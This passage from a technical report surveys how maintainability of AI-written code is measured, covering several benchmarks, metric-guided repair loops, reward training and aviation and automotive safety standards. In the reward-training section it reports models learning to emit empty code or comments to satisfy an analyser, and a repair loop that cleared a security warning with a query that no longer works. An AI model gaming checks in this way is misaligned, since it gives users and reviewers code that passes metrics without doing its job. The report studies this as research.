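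A second analysis looked at code from people who habitually used AI. It estimated that their AI-assisted solutions took 12.6% less time to extend, with a plausible range from 45% less to 33% more. These solutions also had slightly higher CodeHealth scores, by 0.10 points. Borg's employer, CodeScene, would presumably sell more if AI-assisted code were hard to maintain, so commercial interest is a poor explanation for such modest results.

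The average scores are similar, but the code differs somewhat in structure. In the second phase, 55% of the people who extended AI-assisted code made an already complex method worse, often by adding another condition to a search function that already had several. Among people who extended unaided code, 31% did so. This second group more often passed around long lists of simple values (26% against 8%), apparently because the original developers had split the work into more small methods. CodeHealth counts both problems as smells, so the differences partly cancel out in the total score.

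CodeHealth also doesn't show how much code a project contains. One participant in the first phase used AI to add 10,788 lines, most of them comments, tests and a styling library, and got the second-highest score of that phase. The project's score is an average weighted by file size, so adding a lot of clean code raises it even though the next developer has more to maintain.

This experiment can't show whether CodeHealth predicts maintenance time, since both groups started from code with similar scores. It also took place in late 2024, when participants mostly used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor and usually stayed closely involved in writing the code. Code that an agent writes alone might be quite different.

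### One model changing code from many sources

Differences in skill and unplanned breaks make human experiments noisy and expensive. In *MaintainCoder*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025) instead had a single model, GPT-4o-mini, try to make all the follow-up changes to programs written by various systems. They used more than 500 Python tasks based on HumanEval, APPS and three other benchmarks, and changed the requirements of each original problem in four ways: new functionality, a different interface, a different data structure and extra error handling.

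One of those systems was their own MaintainCoder, in which several copies of a model plan the program's structure before writing it. AgentCoder and MapCoder also use several copies of a model, but are designed mainly to get the first version right. The table shows the results for CodeContests, a set of competition problems. The last column is the share of changed tasks for which at least one of five attempts passed the tests.

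| Original author | Maintainability Index | Cyclomatic complexity | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 57.8 | 6.06 | 24.2% |
| AgentCoder with GPT-4o-mini | 62.5 | 7.28 | 18.2% |
| MapCoder with GPT-4o-mini | 66.1 | 7.32 | 25.0% |
| MaintainCoder with GPT-4o-mini | 65.8 | 2.68 | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 55.7 | 6.80 | 26.5% |
| AgentCoder with DeepSeek-V3 | 43.8 | 19.6 | 16.7% |
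| MapCoder with DeepSeek-V3 | 49.0 | 14.6 | 11.4% |
| MaintainCoder with DeepSeek-V3 | 63.1 | 3.64 | 37.9% |

Wang and colleagues point out that the two static metrics contradict each other. MapCoder's code has a better Maintainability Index but a worse complexity score than code from GPT-4o-mini alone. The researchers conclude that such metrics don't reflect maintenance effort, and that measurements taken after a real change are more consistent.

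The DeepSeek-V3 half of their table supports this, but the GPT-4o-mini half doesn't. With DeepSeek-V3, the index and complexity put the four systems in the same order, and success after the change follows that order except that the bottom two are swapped. Complexity ranges from under 4 to almost 20 among these systems, whereas three of the four GPT-4o-mini systems lie between 6 and 7.4. Perhaps complexity predicts trouble when the differences are large but not reliably when they are small, though eight averages are too few to be sure.

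Measurements taken after the change can also conflict. GPT-4o-mini changed a much smaller share of the lines in AgentCoder's programs than in its own (44.9% against 90.1%), which should mean less effort, but it succeeded less often with AgentCoder's programs. The share of changed lines also depends on the length of the original program. MaintainCoder's programs needed changes to 17.4 lines on average, slightly more than the 16.6 for GPT-4o-mini's own. That was only 23.2% of the lines, which suggests that MaintainCoder's programs were much longer.

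Success after a change is still the most relevant number in the table because it measures what a maintainer wants, but it depends on whether the original code was correct as well as on how easy the code is to change. MaintainCoder solved 23% of the original CodeContests problems with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 18% for the model alone, so more of its changes started from a working program.

### Agents extending their own code

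A single change may be too little to expose a bad design, so *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents extend their own programs repeatedly. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new requirement and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add support for JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes and finally three more languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific code at the start may have to rework it twice, while one that kept the languages separate from the search logic only has to add entries for the new languages.

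A program passes a checkpoint under the strict rule if it passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem under this rule. GPT-5.5 had the highest strict pass rate, 14.8% (29 of 196 checkpoints). Without the earlier tests, its rate was 28.1%. The earlier tests matter because one early mistake can fail every later checkpoint. When only tests of explicitly requested behaviour counted, the highest rate for any model was 67.3%.

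Orlanski and colleagues also define two measures of quality. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function first gets a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(source lines)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function of complexity 12 and 36 lines, and two functions of complexity 4 and 9 lines each. Their masses are 72, 12 and 12, so the erosion is 72/96, or 0.75. If a programmer removed two decisions from the large function, its complexity would be 10 and the erosion would drop to 0. A small edit can therefore change the measure sharply in a small program.

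Verbosity is the share of lines that are either duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once:

verbosity = lines that are flagged or duplicated / all lines

Erosion rose during 77% of the attempts, and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions per program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, with an almost identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options.

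Larger programs naturally have more complex functions, so the researchers compared the agents with 473 human-maintained Python repositories:

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share with rising erosion | 77% | 53% |

Erosion also grew about five times as fast per checkpoint in agents' code as per sampled commit in the median human repository. This comparison is less convincing than the averages, because each checkpoint adds a substantial new feature to a young program, while a commit in a mature project may change only a few lines. The verbosity comparison also somewhat favours the human code. The researchers based some of the 137 patterns on wasteful code they had seen agents write, so the list is less likely to include wasteful habits typical of humans.

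The agents had no instructions about quality in these runs. In another experiment, the researchers gave three models an "anti-slop" prompt that listed bad habits to avoid:

| Model and prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict pass rate | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, plain | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4, plain | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
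| GPT-5.4, anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5, plain | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5, anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |

With this prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote code with less erosion than the average human repository. A page of instructions evidently removed most of the difference from human code on this measure, at least in small programs. But the prompt mostly improved the code's initial quality, and quality still got worse from one checkpoint to the next, except with GPT-5.4, whose code improved. Another prompt, which made the agent write a plan first, had a similar but weaker effect.

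The last two columns matter most for whether the scores predict ease of change. The cleaner programs didn't pass more of the later checkpoints, though they should have if erosion and verbosity made code harder for agents to extend. GPT-5.5 more than halved its erosion and passed 11 fewer checkpoints. Cleaner code may have helped, but the extra instructions may have distracted the model enough to cancel the benefit. The experiment can't separate these two effects, but it doesn't support the idea that lower erosion makes an agent's next change more likely to work.

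Pass rates on core functionality fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. Orlanski and colleagues report a fall from 80% to 38% in *SWE-Milestone* (2026), another benchmark in which agents keep developing the same code. Bad structure may partly explain these declines, but later requirements can also be harder, and bugs accumulate even in tidy code.

### Breaking features that used to work

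Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, start from existing projects instead. Each of their 100 tasks uses two versions of a real Python project, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. An agent gets up to 20 rounds to turn the older version into one that passes the newer version's tests. (The 233 days are the length of the project's history, as the researchers clarify on the page for Skylenage's *SWE-CI* dataset. The agents don't work for anything like that long.)

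One copy of the model looks at the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second copy changes the code to meet them. The score for a round is the share of the gap in passing tests between the old version and the new one that the agent has closed. If the old version passes 100 tests and the new one passes 150, a program that passes 130 scores 0.6. If the agent breaks things and only 80 tests pass, the score is −0.2, because the program passes 20% fewer tests than the old version.

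The researchers then combine the rounds into an "EvoScore":

EvoScore = Σ γ^i a_i / Σ γ^i

Here a_i is the score after round i, and a γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 in each of three rounds, and another scores 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. With γ = 1, both get 0.6. With γ = 2, the first still gets 0.6, but the second gets 0.77. Chen and colleagues found that MiniMax, GPT and DeepSeek models dropped in the ranking as γ rose, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models climbed.

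They also counted how often an agent got through a whole task without a regression, meaning a change that makes a previously passing test fail. Most of the 20 models managed this in fewer than 25% of tasks. Only the two Claude Opus models did so in more than half.

These rates sound worse than they are. If an agent has an independent 7% chance of breaking something in each round, its chance of getting through 20 rounds without a regression is 0.93^20, or about 23%. A 3.4% chance per round would give about 50%. Stronger models also tend to finish early, which gives them fewer opportunities to break anything. An agent that breaks a test in round 3 and repairs it in round 4 is still counted as having a regression. Skylenage warns against treating a regression as lasting deterioration.

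Another limitation is that the agent making the changes was not allowed to run any tests. A programmer, or an agent in normal use, would usually run them and catch many regressions before anyone else saw the code. The rates therefore show how often models break things when they can't test their changes.

It is also unclear how far EvoScore measures the maintainability of the agents' code. It relies on messy early changes making later ones harder, but the easy requirements usually get done first, so progress would slow even if every change were well structured. The agents also start from a codebase that people designed, and Orlanski and colleagues argue that an agent working in such a codebase never has to deal with the consequences of its own early design decisions.

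Chen and colleagues also compared static scores on tasks the models had solved. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than the human developers on Pylint, but all 20 did worse on the Maintainability Index. The models also changed fewer lines than the developers did. The researchers conclude that models' code looks clean but has a worse underlying structure, and that the developers changed the extra lines to improve quality.

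A simpler explanation for the shorter changes is that the researchers told the agents to make only necessary changes and not to expand the scope. The human developers had no such restriction, and over 71 commits they probably also did work that the tests don't cover. Some of that work, such as writing documentation or splitting up files, could raise the index without making the tested features easier to change.

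### When a readability improvement lowers the score

A study at the 2026 Mining Software Repositories (MSR) conference looked at commits in which coding agents tried to make code more readable. The Maintainability Index fell in 56.1% of them. Either the agents often made the code worse, or the index is a poor measure of readability.

Agents sometimes replace a plain expression with three layers of helper functions, which lowers the maintainability index. But many good edits also lower it. If a programmer breaks up a long condition and names each part, the program gets more lines and more symbols, and the formula subtracts points for both. Adding six lines to a 30-line program lowers the score by almost 2 points out of 100. Deleting comments that only repeat the code can lower it far more.

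A fall in 56.1% of commits is also not much more than half, roughly what you would expect if the index had little connection with what the agents were trying to do. To decide between the explanations, researchers would have to show programmers the code before and after each commit, without saying which was which, and time them as they answered questions about it or fixed a bug.

### Does readability matter if agents do the maintenance?

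Most of these metrics are designed around human readers, who lose track of deeply nested conditions and forget that the same code appears in other files. Those limits may not matter much if agents make nearly all the changes to a program, as they now seem to at Bun.

Some evidence supports this view. Agents can read a thousand-line function in seconds and search a whole project for copies of a block before editing it. In the anti-slop experiment, tidier code didn't help them pass more checkpoints. Models are also improving quickly, and within each company's range, newer models always did better on SWE-CI. Snorkel AI (2026), which sells data for training and testing models and helped fund SlopCodeBench, reports that Claude Opus 5 passes the behavioural tests on 62.1% of its benchmark's tasks in a single attempt. That is 40% more tasks than Claude Opus 4.8, which implies a pass rate of about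 44% for the older model. Next year's models may have little trouble with code that confuses this year's. And if a model can translate half a million lines in 11 days, a team might reasonably plan to leave bad code alone and replace it when it becomes a problem.

CodeScene, however, has evidence that agents also do better with code that suits people. In its paper *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), language models refactored 5,000 Python files from programming contests and were more likely to preserve the behaviour of files with high CodeHealth. CodeScene sells CodeHealth, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The size problem applies here too, since a low-scoring file may be longer or may solve a harder problem. But in the *MaintainCoder* results, GPT-4o-mini also had the least success with programs of very high complexity.

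Messy code may also cost more to maintain even when the agent succeeds. The average cost of a SlopCodeBench checkpoint grew 2.2 times from the start of a problem to the end, while the share of lines that agents changed fell. Some of the cost increase would happen with any growing program, because the agent has more to read.

The stronger argument for readable code is that people still have to work with it. Borg and colleagues argue that developers must remain able to change code by hand, whoever or whatever wrote it. If an agent fails to fix a payroll program after five attempts, a person has to find the fault, probably in a hurry. Even if the agent seems to succeed, someone may have to decide whether to accept the change. A reviewer who can't follow the code has to rely on the tests, but the maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches that had passed the tests.

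Human readability matters little in a script that its owner will delete next week, but in software that people are responsible for, it seems worth the effort even if agents gain nothing from it. Snorkel AI's benchmark partly accounts for this by reporting a separate "tasteful" solve rate, which also considers bloated code and departures from a project's usual practices.

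## What happens when the metrics become the target?

Developers can try to make generated code more readable by giving the metrics to the model. They can ask for quality in the prompt, send an analyser's findings back to the model for repair, or train the model with rewards calculated from an analyser's output. Each method can improve the scores, but the scores may become less reliable once they are the target, an effect known as Goodhart's law. A model can often remove a warning without making the code any easier to change.

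### Asking for quality in the prompt

The easiest method is to add an instruction such as "write maintainable code". It contains no information about the faults in a particular program, so its effect depends on what the model associates with those words.

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three sizes of the model Qwen2.5-Coder on 519 programming exercises. It counted a program as maintainable if MyPy, a tool that checks how Python code uses types, found no problems. With the largest model, the instruction raised the share of programs without MyPy problems from 15.8% to 23.1%, but the share passing the tests fell from 59.0% to 56.5%. With the smallest model, the share without MyPy problems fell from 21.8% to 18.9%.

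In Kadam's experiments, adding an instruction about code quality raised SonarQube's count of maintainability issues by 4.0 to 7.1 per 1,000 lines across the four models tested, and made the programs 9 to 14% longer. The models may have added helper functions and error handling, which gave the analyser more to flag. The benchmark prompts already stated a requirement, such as a naming rule or a length limit, so these figures show only the effect of adding a further, general instruction.

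Other results are more favourable. Kadam cites a study in which asking the model to act as a developer who follows best practice for maintainability reduced Pylint findings and complexity, but also slightly reduced correctness. On SlopCodeBench, the anti-slop prompt, which listed specific bad habits, also lowered erosion. Specific instructions may work better than general ones, but these studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

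Sun and colleagues tested prompts that ask for better code quality on more realistic work. They had three models patch real software issues, measured the security, maintainability and efficiency of the patches, and concluded that prompting is an unstable way to improve these qualities. Practitioners in their workshops warned that generated code could make technical debt accumulate faster.

### Returning the analyser's findings for repair

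A feedback loop gives the model particular faults to fix. Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, built one from Pylint and Bandit, a security scanner for Python, and tested it with GPT-4o on 470 tasks. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes a program, and the two analysers examine it.
2. The system picks a few findings, favouring serious ones, and marks them in the program's text.
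3. GPT-4o rewrites the whole program.
4. The system runs the tests and the analysers on the new version, and keeps it if its score is at least as good as the old one's.
5. The cycle repeats up to ten times.

The score is minus the sum of the findings' weights if the program passes all its tests, and minus infinity if it fails any. A security finding weighs 10, 20 or 30 depending on severity, and a Pylint finding weighs 3. A passing program with one severe security finding and four Pylint findings therefore scores −42.

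These are the results with up to five findings per round:

| Share of programs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With security findings | 44.6% | 14.9% |
| With style findings | 85.8% | 11.4% |
| With warnings | 57.1% | 13.1% |
| With refactoring suggestions | 13.1% | 1.3% |
| With errors that Pylint can detect | 20.6% | 13.6% |
| Passing the tests | 37.2% | 47.5% |

The loop clearly removes most of what the analysers report. It is less clear that the programs became more correct, because the loop gave the model error messages from the same tests used to measure the pass rates. Some of the ten-point gain could come from overfitting to those tests, a limitation Blyth and colleagues acknowledge. More than half of the programs still failed their tests at the end, though few had style findings left.

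One of their own examples shows how a repair can go wrong. GPT-4o had written a function that counts the rows in a database table, and Bandit flagged the way it built the query. The relevant lines, slightly simplified, are:

```python
# Before
cursor.execute(f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}")

# After
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

The first version is risky because somebody could pass in malicious SQL instead of a table name. A placeholder is the usual remedy, and Blyth and colleagues count this finding as resolved. But SQLite, the database in the example, allows placeholders only for values, not for table names. The new query is safe from injection but fails on every table, so the function can't count anything. It catches the error and prints a message.

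A test with a real table would expose this, and the score is supposed to reject programs that fail. But when both the old and new versions fail, the system keeps the one with less serious findings. The 63% of programs that failed at the start therefore had no protection from the tests until a version passed.

### Refactoring guided by CodeHealth

In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) applied a similar loop to existing code. Earlier studies had found that coding agents asked to refactor tend to rename variables and make other superficial edits. The researchers wanted to know whether CodeScene's reports would lead an agent to make larger structural changes, such as splitting up a long function.

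In the study, an agent refactored each of 24,620 contest solutions in C++, Java and Python twice. In the guided version, the agent requested a list of code smells and a CodeHealth score, rewrote the file, and requested a new report. It was supposed to continue until no smells remained, but could stop earlier. In the unguided version, the same agent followed the same steps but had to find the problems itself. The agent had no access to the tests in either version.

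The researchers counted a refactoring as effective if the program still compiled, passed its tests and had a higher CodeHealth score than before. Guidance raised the share of effective refactorings by 21 to 26 percentage points, depending on the language. The guided agent also made more structural changes, as measured by a separate tool that compares the code before and after.

The guided changes introduced new smells related to coupling, probably because splitting a long function leaves several short ones that have to pass many values to each other. The people who worked without AI in the *Echoes of AI* experiment seem to have made the same trade-off.

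Guidance also helped only files that started above a certain CodeHealth score, about 4.9 in C++ and 7.1 in Python. Below these scores, it made an effective refactoring less likely, mainly because more of the results failed their tests. The evidence for the worst files is thin, since only 10 of the 5,000 Python files started below 6.

The same version of CodeHealth guided the agent and judged the result. Hagatulah and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret success as improvement under CodeScene's rules, not as proof that the code is more maintainable in general. Borg works at CodeScene. The tests independently checked whether the programs still worked, but nobody measured whether the new versions were easier for a person to change.

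The study also can't separate the value of CodeHealth from that of any outside feedback, or of extra computation, since guided runs used three to five times as many tokens. A useful comparison would be to run the unguided agent three or four times on each file and keep the best result.

### Rewards built from an analyser's output

Prompts and loops leave the model itself unchanged. In training, an analyser's output can become part of the reward, so that the model learns to write code the analyser accepts on the first attempt. Yao and colleagues used this reward:

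r = α × r_quality + (1 − α) × r_function

Here r_quality is 1 if the analyser finds no problems and 0 otherwise, r_function is the share of tests passed, and α sets the balance between them. A program that crashes gets −1.

Setting α to 1 rewards quality alone. Yao and colleagues found that the model then learned to produce empty code or comments, which contain nothing for an analyser to flag. Researchers often cite this result as a warning, and Kadam repeats it. Yao and colleagues report it in a short passage explaining why they added tests to the reward. It comes from early experiments on a set of security tasks, and they don't say how often it happened.

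The later experiments do include figures, which show that the damage depends on the model. The table covers the exercises with MyPy checks, for models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Reward | 0.5B: passes tests | 0.5B: clean | 0.5B: both | 7B: passes tests | 7B: clean | 7B: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
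| Tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 7.5% | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

With the quality-only reward, the small model wrote clean programs for nearly every exercise but solved almost none. The large model's correctness fell by only 2.5 points. So a quality-only reward allows empty programs but doesn't always lead to them.

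The tests-only reward barely changed the share of clean programs here, but it did a lot of harm on database tasks. The 7B model passed the tests on 87.1% of those tasks, up from 64.7%, but the share of its programs without a detected security problem fell from 88.2% to 5.9%. The two smaller models showed the same pattern. This is direct evidence that training on tests alone can make code worse in ways the tests don't cover, at least on these 85 tasks.

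Combining the two rewards worked well in every experiment, but the formula has an odd property. Suppose the task is to read a year and print whether it is a leap year, the tests include no century years, and α is 0.5:

| Program | r_quality | r_function | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty file | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Correct rule, no type annotations | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correct rule, with type annotations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
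| Rule without centuries, with type annotations | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the empty file counts as running without a crash, it receives the same reward as a correct program that lacks type annotations. Kadam avoided this by training models with a reward that required a program to pass the tests and have no findings. Neither reward distinguishes between the last two rows, because MyPy does not check how a program handles centuries.

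Yao and colleagues measured quality with the same detectors that supplied the reward, so a score of 92% shows that the model learned to pass MyPy's checks. Type annotations help maintainers, but a fully annotated program can still have meaningless names and a 200-line function.

### Do these techniques beat drawing several answers?

Most published techniques seem to improve the quality they target. Kadam reviewed 628 studies and sorted their results by technique, and the targeted quality improved in 76% of cases. The review covered readability and maintainability, efficiency, and security, and treated correctness separately. Apart from correctness, which 526 studies measured, only 70 studies (11%) measured any quality other than the one they targeted. For most security techniques, for example, the effect on readability is unknown.

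Many techniques also call the model several times, so a fair comparison would give the baseline the same number of calls. In Kadam's baseline, usually called best-of-n, the model writes several answers independently and revises none of them. The system discards those that fail the example tests in the task and keeps the one with the fewest and least serious analyser findings.

These are his results for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. In every column except the first, the model was allowed four calls per task. The runs with the quality instruction and the trained model also used best-of-four to choose an answer.

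| | One answer | Best of four | Quality instruction | Analyser loop | Trained on tests and findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SonarQube maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 26.5 | 19.2 | 24.7 | 10.2 | 12.9 |
| Cognitive complexity per function | 9.8 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| Rating by a judging model (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 4.48 | 4.03 | 3.94 | 4.51 |
| Programs both working and secure | 49.5% | 55.4% | 58.9% | 56.3% | 56.2% |
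| Pass rate on HumanEval+ | 96.1% | 94.0% | 98.0% | 86.1% | 88.3% |
| Pass rate on later contests | 27.7% | 29.1% | 28.1% | 28.5% | 28.1% |

The analyser loop, which Kadam modelled on the one by Blyth and colleagues, had by far the fewest SonarQube issues. SonarQube also imports reports from the analysers that drove the loop, so it isn't an independent measure here. The judging model rated the loop's code well below the best-of-four code, and the differences in complexity and security between the two were within the margin of error. Across all four models, the loop also had fewer security findings than best-of-four, but it had little advantage on measures the analysers don't compute.

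Human raters saw little difference between the techniques. Kadam and a colleague rated a sample of 440 programs for readability and maintainability without knowing which technique had produced each one. The colleague rated most of them. On a five-point scale, every technique's average was within 0.19 points of the average for best-of-four, less than the margin of error of about 0.26. Nearly halving the number of SonarQube issues apparently did not make the code noticeably easier to read.

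Kadam then compared 66 published techniques on the same Gemma model, using one main measure for each type of target. Of these, 51 did better than a single answer on every measure of their target. But only one beat best-of-n on its main measure by more than the margin of error, while 22 did worse and the other 43 were within the margin of error. With 66 comparisons, you would expect about two wins by chance.

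This comparison is somewhat unfair to the techniques. The baseline averaged just over four calls per task, while most of the training techniques used one and a typical prompting technique used about two. When Kadam gave the baseline roughly as many calls as each family of techniques, 19 of the 66 techniques beat it on every measure of their target, up from 16, but he didn't test whether these leads exceeded the margin of error. The baseline also had an advantage on readability, because it chooses its answers partly by Pylint findings and the main readability measure was the Pylint score. Analyser loops have the same kind of advantage in their own studies.

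Kadam is the work's only author, and he relied heavily on models. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the papers, extracted most of the data and helped draft the text. It was also the main judge of the code and one of the models under test. Kadam reviewed its decisions and discloses all of this. A colleague at his company checked a sample of the extracted directions of effect and disagreed with about 21% of them, so the 76% is only approximate. The experiments depend less on the extraction, and a second judging model from OpenAI gave broadly similar results, but they would be more convincing if an independent team repeated them.

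### Correctness on old and new exercises

The most worrying figures in the Gemma table are the pass rates on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests. The analyser loop lowered the pass rate by almost 10 points, even though it kept a revision only if the program still passed the example tests. Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate fell by about 6 points in the same way.

The losses did not recur on programming contests held after 1 July 2026, which none of the models could have seen in training. On those contests, no technique differed from a single answer by more than the margin of error of about 6 points. A small loss could have gone undetected, but a loss of 10 points would have been visible.

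One explanation is that the models' training data included HumanEval problems, and revising a memorized solution tends to spoil it. Another is that when a model already solves 96% of the problems, revision can fix few solutions but break many. Kadam says his data can't distinguish between the two. The second would also help explain why Blyth and colleagues got the opposite result, since their programs started with a pass rate of 37% and improved. Kadam's weakest model, which started at 81%, also improved with the loop.

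The loop can still lower scores on new tasks, however. On DeepSWE, a set of repository tasks released in July 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75.2% with a single attempt and 66.2% with the loop, a drop larger than the margin of error. None of the other three main models had a clear loss there. Feeding findings back can evidently damage working code, but how often depends on the model and the task.

### Keeping the signal, the measure and the tests apart

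Three things are easy to confuse in this research: the signal that the model tries to improve, the measure that researchers report, and the check on whether the program still works. Here is how the main studies handled them:

| Study | Signal | Main quality measure | Correctness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blyth and colleagues | Pylint and Bandit | Pylint and Bandit | The tests used in the loop |
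| Hagatulah and colleagues | CodeHealth | CodeHealth | Tests hidden from the agent |
| Yao and colleagues (maintainability) | MyPy and tests | MyPy | Tests on new exercises |
| Kadam (analyser loop) | Pylint, Bandit and another security scanner | Complexity, judging models, security tests and human ratings | Hidden tests, including new contests |

If the same metric is used to guide a model and to evaluate it, an improvement shows little more than that the model can pass the tool's checks. For example, in Kadam's comparison of 29 security techniques, 23 produced code with fewer detected vulnerabilities than best-of-n, but only 6 produced a higher share of programs that were both secure and working.

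People who read the code may also disagree with the tool. Kadam cites a user study of CORE, which uses models to repair problems found by CodeQL. Reviewers in that study rejected 55% of the revisions that CodeQL accepted. Kadam also cites a case in which practically empty output got a perfect Maintainability Index and had no code smells. A correctness check would catch the empty output, but probably not a repair that works but is awkward. To catch awkward repairs, researchers need a quality measure that the model wasn't optimising, ideally the time maintainers take to make a real change.

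Analysers share many rules, so replacing Pylint with SonarQube gives only a partly independent check. The correctness tests also need to be independent, because a loop that has seen them can overfit to them. These problems matter little to a team that only wants fewer Pylint warnings, perhaps because its automated checks reject code that has any. An analyser loop works well for that purpose, provided the team also runs tests that the loop has never used.

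## Can safety standards be applied to code written by a language model?

A team that writes software for brakes or flight controls has to do more than clear Pylint warnings. It also has to convince somebody else, such as a customer, an independent assessor or an aviation authority, that the software is safe enough to use. Safety standards describe the evidence this takes. The main ones predate language models that write useful programs, so they were written with human programmers and conventional tools in mind.

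### What the four standards require

IEC 61508 is a general standard for safety systems that contain electronics, such as the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant. ISO 26262 applies to road vehicles, DO-178C to aircraft software, and IEC 62304 to medical device software. All four have levels that depend on how much harm a failure could cause or how much risk the software has to remove.

| Standard | Levels, from lowest to highest | Use of the highest level |
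|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | Safety functions that must reduce risk the most |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL A to ASIL D | Life-threatening failures in common driving situations that drivers can hardly control |
| DO-178C | Level E to level A | Failures that could cause a catastrophic accident |
| IEC 62304 | Class A to class C | Failures that could cause death or serious injury |

The letters are easy to mix up because level A is the strictest for aircraft but class A is the most lenient for medical devices.

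DO-178C shows most clearly how the demands rise. It lists objectives that a team must meet, and for some of them somebody other than the developer must do the checking:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives with an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |

Level A has nine more objectives than level C, but requires six times as many independent checks. The other standards also become stricter as severity increases. IEC 62304 requires a detailed design for each unit of class C software but not for class A. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 list techniques with a strength of recommendation for each level.

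### From requirement to review

Finished code with passing tests is not enough under these standards, because an assessor also has to see what each part is for. Suppose that software controls the relief valve of a steam boiler. The development might go like this:

1. The system requirement is that the pressure must never exceed 10 bar.
2. The software requirement is to open the valve when automatic control is on and the pressure is above 9 bar, and also whenever the operator presses the manual release button.
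3. The design gives this decision to one function, which runs every 50 milliseconds.
4. A programmer writes the function.
5. A tester works out test cases from the software requirement and runs them.
6. A reviewer compares the code with the design and the requirement, and records any problems.

Traceability means that the team keeps a record of the links between these steps. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes how this works at level A of DO-178C. Every requirement must lead forward to code and tests, and every piece of code must lead back to a requirement. Code without a requirement counts against the applicant even if it works correctly. (Zietsman uses the aviation rules to argue for his own framework for AI governance documents, but his account of traceability doesn't depend on that framework.)

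Independence means that the person who checks an item did not develop it. Under DO-178C, a tool can also provide independence if it performs a check equivalent to the human one. When a check of low-level requirements needs independence, the programmer who wrote the code must not write its test cases. A programmer who misread "whenever the operator presses the button" would probably repeat the mistake in the tests.

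### Statement, decision and MC/DC coverage

The programmer's function for the boiler might contain this decision in C, where `&&` means "and" and `||` means "or":

```c
if ((automatic && pressure_high) || button) {
    open_valve();
}
```

If the three conditions are labelled A, B and C, the decision is (A and B) or C. Each test can be written as three letters. For example, TTF means that A and B are true and C is false.

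Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. TTF does this by itself, because it opens the valve. Decision coverage requires the whole decision to be true in at least one test and false in another, which TTF and FTF achieve together. But C is false in both tests, so code that left out the button would still pass them.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough here:

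| Test | Automatic control (A) | High pressure (B) | Button (C) | Valve opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | on | yes | not pressed | yes |
| FTF | off | yes | not pressed | no |
| TFF | on | no | not pressed | no |
| TFT | on | no | pressed | yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A affects the outcome. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT for C. Testing every combination would take eight tests instead of these four. The difference grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten separate conditions has 1,024 combinations but needs at least 11 tests for MC/DC.

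The standards ask for these kinds of coverage at different levels:

| Coverage | DO-178C | ISO 26262 (highly recommended) | IEC 61508 (highly recommended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Levels A to C | ASIL A and B | SIL 2 to 4 |
| Decision or branch | Levels A and B | ASIL B to D | SIL 3 and 4 |
| MC/DC | Level A | ASIL D | SIL 4 |

IEC 62304 does not set a coverage level.

Tests that achieve full MC/DC can still miss some simple mistakes. If the programmer had misplaced the brackets and written A and (B or C), all four tests would give the same results as before and would also achieve MC/DC for the wrong version. But the manual release would work only while automatic control was on. A tester who started from the requirement, which includes the word "whenever", would have good reason to press the button with automatic control off.

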